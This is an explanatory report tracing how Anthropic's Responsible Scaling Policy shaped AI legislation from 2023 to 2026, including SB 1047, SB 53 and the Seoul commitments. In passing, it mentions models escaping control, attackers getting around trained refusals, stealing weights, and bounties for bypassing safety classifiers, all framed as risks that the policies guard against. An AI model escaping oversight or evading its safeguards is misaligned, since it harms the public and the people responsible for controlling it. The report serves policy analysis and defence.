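# How Anthropic Used Its Scaling Policy as a Model for AI Law, 2023 to 2026

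## Scaling policies and the kinds of law that could be built on them

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, following an idea from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such documents are generally called safety frameworks, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. These frameworks cover catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. Anthropic's other rules cover more ordinary harms, such as misinformation.

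Anthropic hoped that the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) would be a prototype for other developers and might inform regulators about good practice. A legislature that takes up the suggestion could order companies to publish such a document, set a standard for its contents, let courts use it against them after a disaster, or require an outside examiner to review models before release. These are very different laws, and much of the argument since 2023 has been about which of them to pass.

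### What a scaling policy contains

The policy's design is easier to see in the 2024 version than in the February 2026 rewrite, which separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The 2024 version starts from two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company's existing precautions would no longer be enough. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second, on AI research, covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a watch list without setting a threshold for them.

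Anthropic committed to running a full assessment of whether a model had reached a threshold whenever the model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. In practice, this meant a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better methods as well as raw computing power) or six months of accumulated refinements. Staff had to make the case that the model was well short of the threshold, and if they couldn't, the company would treat the model as if it had crossed it. They also had to test versions without the usual trained refusals, on the assumption that an attacker might get around the refusals or steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

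Crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic grouped these into AI Safety Levels, and in October 2024 all its models were at the baseline, ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the weights. The security standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others, but not state programs that single out Anthropic. If the company could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it would take equally strong interim measures. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company met the security standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

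The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decisions on tests and safeguards. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, receive the reports. To amend the policy, the same two people propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text before it takes effect. Nobody outside the company can veto an amendment. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, several of them minor revisions.

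### One threshold, worked through

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the 2024 policy, testers assess how much further someone with a basic science background, enough money and up to a year to spend would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. They map the likely routes to an attack, look for the steps where a novice would normally get stuck, and check whether the model gets the novice past them. If it does for some of the steps, and staff can no longer argue that the threshold is comfortably far away, ASL-3 applies. Before release, the company then has to show that people who try persistently are highly unlikely to extract such help consistently, that the weights are well protected, and that the model does not already need the level above ASL-3.

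In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed those protections, and kept open the option of removing them if later tests cleared it. The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and offered bounties to outsiders who found ways around them. It also had more than 100 security controls, including an early version of a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. (The weights are a very large file, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is easier to catch.) Anthropic alone decided, under uncertainty, to apply these protections, and a less careful company could have concluded from the same test results that they were unnecessary.

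### Voluntary policies across the industry

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted similar policies. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these policies, listed six companies that had promised to publish one but had not yet done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

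By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies measure the same danger differently. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's uses 2023 as the baseline. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

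None of these documents has legal force of its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework". A developer therefore mostly decides for itself what happens when it breaks its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The change may well have been sensible, since the company said the shorter interval had produced rushed tests, but no regulator had any say in it.

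### Four kinds of law

Imagine a large developer with a poor policy. The policy says the company will test each new model for biological weapons risk with a short multiple-choice quiz in the week before release. The company will treat a model as dangerous only if it can design a pandemic virus with no human help, and will then "consider appropriate measures". The chief executive can change any of this at any time. The company follows the policy exactly, and its next model stays below the threshold even though it would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon.

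This policy would mostly survive under a transparency mandate, which is a legal duty to publish a safety framework and test results and to be truthful about them. Such a mandate leaves the content of the framework to the company. The main American example is California's SB 53, which became law in 2025. The statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable and expensive models. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training, and counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *SB 53*, a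 legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the approach "light-touch".

The imaginary company would have to write something under all ten headings and summarize its risk assessments whenever it released a model. If the chief executive materially changed the policy, the company would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company could legally rely on the quiz as long as it didn't lie about it. The hope is that researchers, customers and journalists will read the policy and make the company regret relying on the quiz. The mandate also makes the company's promises legally binding, so on a literal reading a three-day delay like Anthropic's would be a violation. This helps against developers that promise a lot and do little, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to have their companies promise less.

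The quiz itself would violate a prescriptive rule, which is a legal duty to meet a safety standard, or take a measure, that the state has specified. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required a "safety and security protocol" with enough protections to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included, for example, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed such a risk, and required a yearly independent audit. It was milder than a statute with a list of compulsory tests because it mostly left the choice of measures to the company, but the company could not choose its own level of safety. A court could easily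 find that a multiple-choice quiz falls short of reasonable care.

A prescriptive rule has most effect when the state can act against a company for inadequate safety practices before any harm occurs, which is called pre-harm enforcement. One of the main disputes over SB 1047 was how much pre-harm enforcement the bill should allow. Such enforcement is difficult because officials and judges need some idea of what an adequate test looks like, and Anthropic conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluations could not yet establish how wide a margin to leave below a threshold.

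Under liability law, the imaginary company would face no penalty on the day it published its policy. California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", a rule that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* set out as background to the bill. A legislature could build on this rule by telling courts to weigh the quality of a developer's safety framework when they decide whether it was careless. If a novice then used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would show the quiz to a jury. That prospect should push the company to write a better policy in advance. The deterrence model, Anthropic's 2024 alternative to pre-harm enforcement, relied on this incentive. Companies would be free to choose their safeguards but more likely to be liable if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe. The model works only as far as plaintiffs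 can trace the harm to the company's AI and the company can pay for it, and neither is a safe assumption for an event that kills thousands of people.

If a law required both outside evaluation and permission to deploy, the company's own policy would be nearly irrelevant. An independent evaluator would run its own tests and find that the model helps novices, and a regulator would refuse to approve the release. A law could also require evaluation alone, in which case the finding might go to the government or the public, but the company could still release the model. SB 1047 required audits but not permission, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved some way toward outside evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles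 for legislation, among them testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Compulsory permission offers the most protection against a bad policy but probably imposes the greatest burden, since careful developers would have to wait for approval along with careless ones, and an evaluator's mistakes could delay any developer's model or let a dangerous one through.

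Congress can override whichever of these a state chooses. This is called preemption, and because of it, a federal bill can't be judged by its own requirements alone. A federal transparency mandate would add a minimum duty in every state, but with broad preemption it could also eliminate a state's audits or safety standards. The company with the quiz would then comply nationwide as long as it was honest. This was a central complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, which it modified, but still "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of the state law it would have displaced. Other critics make nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic wants too much regulation and is engaged in regulatory capture, in which a company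 shapes rules to serve its own interests.

### Timeline

- September 19, 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- February 7, 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California, a date recorded in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill tracker's page.
- July 2024: Anthropic asks for amendments to SB 1047.
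- August 28–29, 2024: The California legislature passes an amended SB 1047.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill. He then convenes a working group on frontier models, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts, and the group reports in June 2025.
- July 2025: Anthropic proposes a federal transparency standard. The European Union publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which also relies on company safety frameworks.
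- September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53, and Newsom signs it on September 29. It takes effect on January 1, 2026, with civil penalties that the state's Attorney General enforces, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.0, takes effect.
- June 2026: Anthropic calls for mandatory evaluation of frontier models.
- October 2026: Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks.
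- November 30, 2026: Amodei publishes the five principles, five weeks or so before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, the setting that Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described.

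## From company policy to proposed model for law, 2023 to mid-2024

Anthropic asked the US government for binding rules on AI testing about three months before it had a scaling policy. These first requests were stricter in several respects than the federal transparency standard it proposed in 2025.

### Requests before the policy

In June 2023 Anthropic answered a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. Much of Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* is about disclosure. It proposes requiring companies to report how they evaluate their models and what they find, though not publicly if that would expose trade secrets. Before starting a large training run, a developer would also register the run confidentially with its home government and submit a safety plan. Anthropic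 suggested 10^26 FLOP as a plausible cutoff for registration, the figure that SB 53 later used to define a frontier developer.

Other requests went well beyond disclosure. Anthropic wanted the government to require that, before release, models undergo external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find dangerous behavior. In the long term, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, could set evaluation standards for companies to follow. Once researchers had established a risk threshold, the government could require all models to be evaluated against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would notify regulators and halt deployment until someone had determined what safeguards the model needed. Anthropic did not say who would decide this.

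The company attached large caveats. Nearly everyone skilled at red teaming worked for an AI company, so the law could not require outside testing until there were good outside testers. Anthropic also urged policymakers not to write static standards in the near term, and to treat testing as joint research between auditors and companies. This would make auditors dependent on the companies they audited, a conflict of interest that Anthropic acknowledged. It proposed staff exchanges that would temporarily place auditors inside companies, similar to the embedded evaluators later included in Amodei's 2026 principles.

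Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee more bluntly on July 25 that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven companies had just promised the White House to do some testing, and Amodei said Congress could go further by making tests mandatory for all models and requiring a pass before deployment. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted stringent cybersecurity standards for companies that store frontier models. Of the kinds of law that a legislature might build on a safety framework, his proposal is closest to one that requires companies to get permission before they release a model.

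The urgency came mainly from the risk of biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making one, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and in 2023 he concluded from this that the government should fund research on measurement alongside the mandatory tests, with NIST in charge. Anthropic later used much the same premise about testing to argue against detailed rules.

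### The policy becomes a "prototype"

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other developers would adopt the approach and that competition would then push them to solve safety problems, a dynamic it called a "race to the top". It did not ask for a law, but it hoped policymakers would find the document "useful inspiration".

The first version of the policy already included the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state training models so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, when the company might loosen the restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Anthropic wrote the policy in the spirit of emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States,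 as well as METR's framework.

By then, the British government was asking AI companies about their safety practices, including "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its response that October, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Amodei connected these policies to law a few weeks later at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries met for the first international summit on AI safety. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) described scaling policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it".

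He did not want governments to write Anthropic's policy literally into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly wrong in places. Companies would refine the idea, and governments would turn the best elements of each policy into "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". So in November 2023 Anthropic was prototyping a system of outside tests, which is much more than a duty to publish. A few days later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) repeated the claim and added that the policy was "crucially, not" an alternative to regulation. The company was still calling its policy a prototype in October 2024.

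### How a voluntary policy was supposed to become law

METR, then called ARC Evals, had set out the reasoning in September. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, together give roughly this sequence. (Hubinger is an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy.)

1. Within a few months, more than one developer adopts a reasonably strong policy.
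2. Outsiders compare the policies and attack their weak points, while the developers run the tests and deal with the practical problems.
3. Several developers end up with policies that have worked in practice, along with staff who know how to carry them out, and most of the industry follows.
4. Governments use these practices as the basis for binding rules on everyone, including the companies that held out.

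A test of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons shows what the middle steps might contribute. One company writes a test, finds its questions too easy to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and replaces them with supervised laboratory tasks. A second company copies the new version. When a legislator proposes requiring something similar, opponents can no longer say that nobody knows how to do it, and the regulator can hire people who have already done it.

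Hubinger argued for starting with companies on political grounds. He said governments respond well when 80% of an industry has committed to safety standards and the rest is "charging ahead recklessly", because the remedy is obvious. He also said companies accept limits on future models more easily than limits on products they already sell. METR added that a conditional policy could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous.

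The last step is the weakest, because a legislature can copy the form of a scaling policy without its thresholds or any promise to stop. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves, but nothing in the sequence requires legislators to listen to those outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with framing the idea, later described a more modest hope in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Voluntary practices would be a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. On that view, weak laws would not refute the theory, but they would make it much less attractive.

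### Third-party testing, with a longer timetable

Anthropic gave its most detailed statement of what it wanted from the prototype in March 2024. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) calls testing under Anthropic's own policy "insufficient" because it depends on decisions by a single private company. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing for widely deploying a model, as it already requires safety testing for medicines and cars.

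The tests would have two stages. Companies would first run a fast automated check, designed to accept some false alarms rather than miss a danger. If it found a possible problem, experts would examine the model more thoroughly. National security was the obvious place to start, since governments hold classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. Anthropic wanted only a small set of legally required tests, and only for the largest systems, so that smaller companies could afford to comply.

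Anthropic's goal had changed little since the Senate testimony, but its timetable had. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that new models "should have to pass" tests. Eight months later Anthropic said it wasn't obvious what standards would be appropriate, and proposed trial runs first. It also adopted a principle of "minimal viable policy", arguing that regulations are hard to remove once passed. These positions could reflect a wish to delay regulation, or the experience of trying to build the tests and finding it harder than expected. Anthropic itself did at least raise the danger of regulatory capture, and argued that testing bodies independent of large companies would reduce it.

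### Sixteen promises in Seoul

By then other companies had begun to follow Anthropic's example. A later review, posted under the forum announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the policy a likely "substantial catalyst" for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and for the commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories of those commitments included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and most of the leading American developers.

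Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to use the framework to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies would report publicly on all this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

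The practice had spread as METR had hoped, in eight months. But the companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and the text contains no penalty for breaking a promise. The imaginary company that tests for biological weapons with a short quiz could probably have signed. Recent events also gave reason to doubt such promises. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

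### Christiano's case and the fear of false reassurance

The sharpest dispute about the strategy took place in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Paul Christiano (2023) defended the strategy in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. METR credits Christiano with much of the design of scaling policies, but he didn't think they were enough, because some companies would never adopt one, oversight would be poor, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

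Christiano argued that voluntary policies make such regulation more likely. He said they show what companies can already do, which helps a government justify a rule, make it more respectable to say that AI development may need serious precautions, and give critics something specific to attack. He added that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He estimated that very good ones could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, but explained in a comment that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development" when he gave that figure, so it is weak evidence of what companies could achieve alone.

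Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards and studied nuclear safety, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). American regulators require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. In its policy, Anthropic said only that certain dangerous outcomes were "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos argued that without a number, nobody could tell whether the safeguards were sufficient or hold the company to its word. He also attacked METR's suggestion that a developer might keep going if less careful rivals were creating unacceptable risks. He believed such a clause would void the commitment, because every company thinks of itself as one of the careful ones.

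Campos objected to the path from policy to law because of this vagueness. He argued that policymakers would struggle to tell an ambitious scaling policy from a weak one because the differences are in technical details. Companies would lobby for the weak one, and governments would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. Campos would have welcomed an extremely ambitious version as law. But he wanted companies to rename the existing documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments", state in them that they "should not be implemented as public policies", and point readers to rules that would be sufficient. Akash Wasil, commenting on Hubinger's essay, also feared that policymakers would get "a misleadingly positive impression".

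METR responded to the worry by editing its page on October 26 to say that it did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". *Responsible Scaling*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also supported the complaint about numbers. It compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. The most that other industries tolerate is a yearly chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion of an event that kills a thousand people or more, and IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. It recommended that a government or industry body eventually standardize the thresholds. This is compatible with Christiano's view, since he wanted outsiders to find such faults, but it requires governments to replace the company's judgment with their own.

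### What would prove either side right

Much of the disagreement is about whether a weak first law could be improved in time. One reader agreed with Campos that existing policies were insufficient, but argued that enacting them would make better rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving legislators new chances. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before governments could revise the law. He asked for evidence of a safety framework in any industry improving substantially within five years, and wrote that in aviation this had taken decades and a series of crashes.

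For Christiano to be right, companies would have to copy the policies voluntarily and tighten them as they gained experience. A legislature would then have to pass a law that requires more than companies already do, and the law's supporters would have to cite company practice as proof that the requirements are workable. A law that only required transparency would be weaker evidence that he was right.

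Campos's fears would come true if lawmakers cited voluntary policies as a reason to drop a stricter rule, or if a weak first law stayed in place while models became more dangerous. His argument would also be stronger if companies loosened their promises because of competition.

There is evidence for both sides. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so company policies can lead to law. But a commenter on Hubinger's essay wrote in early 2025 that the plan looked worse than it had before, and that there was no likely path to reasonable policies at 80% of companies if powerful AI came soon. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was no longer committed to withholding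 a potentially unsafe model if a rival had released one first. This is close to the clause Campos had warned about.

None of this shows what legislators would have done without scaling policies. The best available evidence comes from cases where a company with a scaling policy had to take a position on a stricter bill that had already been proposed, as Anthropic did with SB 1047 in July 2024.

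## What Anthropic asked California to change in SB 1047, July 2024

On July 23, 2024, when SB 1047 was before the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic told the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature accepted a long list of amendments. The most important amendments would have redesigned the bill around the deterrence model.

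### The bill before the letter

Anthropic was responding to the July 3 version of the bill, which the bill tracker LegiScan (2024) reproduces in *Bill Text: CA SB1047*. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

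Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. Following the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The bill specified only that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to state which tests and results would be sufficient, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. After training, the developer would have had to assess the model and add reasonable safeguards, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained.

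Developers would have had to send each protocol to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, along with yearly certificates of compliance signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury. The Division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and written safety guidance that developers had to "consider". From 2028, every developer would have needed a yearly independent audit.

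The Attorney General could sue over any violation without waiting for harm. For violations from 2026 onward, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A first violation with a $100 million model could therefore cost up to about $10 million. But a court could order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Before that point, the state's main remedy was a penalty that was fairly small for a company able to afford such a model.

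### The "safety core"

Anthropic (2024) wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have a plan such as a safety and security protocol, be honest and transparent with the public about how it worked, and have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic also conceded that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on its own.

Anthropic used its own policy as its main evidence that such a law was workable. It described the bill's protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, another AI developer. Anthropic had by then applied its policy to two major product launches and found it effective, and a reasonable burden for any company with the resources to train a $100 million model.

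Anthropic used the same experience to argue that the state should not enforce what a protocol contained. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and many ambiguities still came up during the first launch. Officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do worse, especially since, in Anthropic's view, the science was too immature for anyone to know the best practices. This is a good reason not to write one company's test procedures into a statute, but the bill mostly set a goal and let the developer choose the tests. The argument applies better to the Division's future guidance, which could have become a detailed rulebook in practice.

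Anthropic also cited Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony as evidence that dangerous capabilities were likely in the near future, but left out the compulsory tests he had called for in it.

### The deterrence model

Anthropic proposed replacing most enforcement before harm occurred with liability afterward. Any company that trained a model costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. If the protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack.

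Anthropic explained the last part by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can, in principle, train an AI model not to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This was a substantial concession from a company that sells access to such models, because it gives up the defense that the company merely made a tool.

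The proposal resembled a provision already in the bill. The July 3 text told the Division to draft jury instructions comparing a developer's protocol with those of similar developers, though the state's Judicial Council could decline to adopt them. Anthropic wanted the statute itself to make the protocol's quality a factor in deciding whether a developer had exercised "reasonable care". Its letter used stronger wording elsewhere, saying that a developer would share liability if its deficient protocol contributed to a catastrophe. If quality were only one factor, a court could still excuse a developer whose protocol was deficient.

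A similar mismatch affects pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic's summary limits it to "honesty and transparency", meaning that the state makes sure companies publish their protocols and do not misrepresent whether they follow them. The detailed list of amendments, one page later, would let the state act on three grounds:

- failure to develop, publish or implement a protocol;
- materially false statements about a protocol;
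- imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety.

The proposal's detailed list gives the state more grounds to sue than the summary suggests. Suppose a company promises to test its models every month, then stops and openly says so. Under the summary, it has violated nothing because it has been honest, but under the detailed list, the state can sue it for failing to implement its protocol. The ground of imminent risk could apply even to a company that follows its protocol perfectly.

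Even so, *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB 1047 Amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong that went through the letter item by item, concluded that the changes would have removed the bill's main mechanism for preventing catastrophes in advance. The post added that this mechanism might also have imposed unjustified economic costs, and expressed uncertainty about whether the bill was good on balance. It also asked who would judge the quality of a protocol under Anthropic's version. Courts are probably harder for an industry to capture than a small state agency, but judges and juries are not experts in AI.

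### The other requests

Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature adopted all of Anthropic's amendments. If the legislature adopted only some, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

| Subject | Bill of July 3, 2024 | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the protocol | Must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Up to the company |
| Suits before harm | Over any violation | Only on the three grounds above |
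| Liability after a catastrophe | Draft jury instructions compare protocols | Statute makes the protocol's quality a factor in "reasonable care" |
| Frontier Model Division | Writes guidance, receives reports, updates computing thresholds | Abolish; the existing Government Operations Agency may raise the thresholds |
| Access to the protocol | Copy to the Division | Public version with redactions |
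| Test procedures | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | Less precision |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who report violations or unreasonable risks | Direct employees who report false statements or noncompliance with the protocol |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| False certificates | Penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury or criminal penalties |
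| Harshest remedy | Deletion of the model | "Full securing": a minimal number of copies under high security |
| Critical harm | Includes "other grave harms" of comparable severity | Drop this category; exclude US military and intelligence operations |
| Cloud customers | Providers check who is buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and why | Delete |
| Prices | Developers and cloud providers publish uniform price schedules | Delete |

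The pricing rule had little to do with catastrophes, and the LessWrong post agreed with Anthropic that it should be removed. Anthropic also said the cloud-customer checks duplicated federal requirements. That objection was reasonable as long as the federal requirements lasted, but the post pointed out that a new president could easily repeal them if they rested on an executive order.

The request on whistleblowers is harder to defend. Under the July 3 text, an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk could tell the Attorney General, even if the employer had broken no law. Anthropic worried about leaks of intellectual property and "spurious" complaints. It also objected to covering every contractor and subcontractor, which might include food vendors. Anthropic's version kept the state's power to act on imminent risks but made it harder for the state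 to find out about them. An engineer whose company carefully followed a bad protocol may be the only person able to report such a risk, and that engineer would have lost the bill's extra protection, though California's existing whistleblower law would have remained in force.

Anthropic said that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people handling the incident. That is plausible for a minor failure of a company's controls. But the bill's definition of an incident also included theft of a model's weights, and a thief could do a lot with a stolen model in 15 days. Anthropic also did not say who would receive the reports once the Division was gone.

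For fine-tuned models, Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the cost of the original model, whichever was greater. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million, so the 10% figure would always have applied. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, the bill's own threshold was roughly $30 million. Anthropic's threshold would then have been stricter for fine-tuning a model that cost less than about $300 million, and looser for a more expensive one.

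The letter did not mention the yearly audits, but the state could not have enforced them before harm occurred, because a missed audit was not among the three grounds for a suit. The legislature accepted only some of the requested changes in August, and Anthropic (2024) then complained to Governor Newsom that the auditing provisions still allowed some enforcement before harm.

### A $600 million attack

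Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a new model. Most of its rivals test each new model by giving it hacking tools and letting it attack a simulated power company. This developer's protocol omits that test and relies on written questions about hacking. A year after release, criminals follow precise instructions from the model, which they could not have found elsewhere, and shut down part of California's electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage.

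Under the July 3 bill, the Division has the protocol before the attack, and its staff may notice the gap. The Attorney General can then sue, arguing that written questions cannot provide reasonable assurance. The penalty is at most $20 million, or $60 million if the company has violated the law before. A court probably can't order changes to the model yet, because the model has harmed nobody and no attack is known to be imminent. The missing test is likely to cost far less than $20 million, so a warning from the state might be enough to get the company to run it. All of this depends on officials knowing which tests matter and a court agreeing with them.

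Under Anthropic's version, the company publishes its protocol, and a researcher may notice that a test is missing, unless the relevant passage is redacted. The researcher can complain publicly. The Attorney General can't sue over the omission, but could if the company had falsely claimed to run the test. An employee who reports the omission to the state gets no new protection, because the company is following its protocol.

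The two versions differ less in what can happen after the attack. Under the July 3 bill, the Attorney General can seek damages, punitive damages and an order to shut down or delete the model. Victims can also sue under other laws, which the bill leaves in place, and a jury may hear how the protocol compares with those of other companies. That comparison has a firmer legal basis under Anthropic's version, because the statute makes it relevant to reasonable care whenever damage exceeds $500 million.

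The victims still have to link the missing test to the blackout by showing that it would have revealed the model's ability, and that the developer would then have added safeguards that stopped the criminals. The developer will reply that the test was not yet standard, or that the model would have passed it. If the victims win, the developer shares liability with the criminals, who probably can't pay much. Anthropic did not say how a court should divide the damages.

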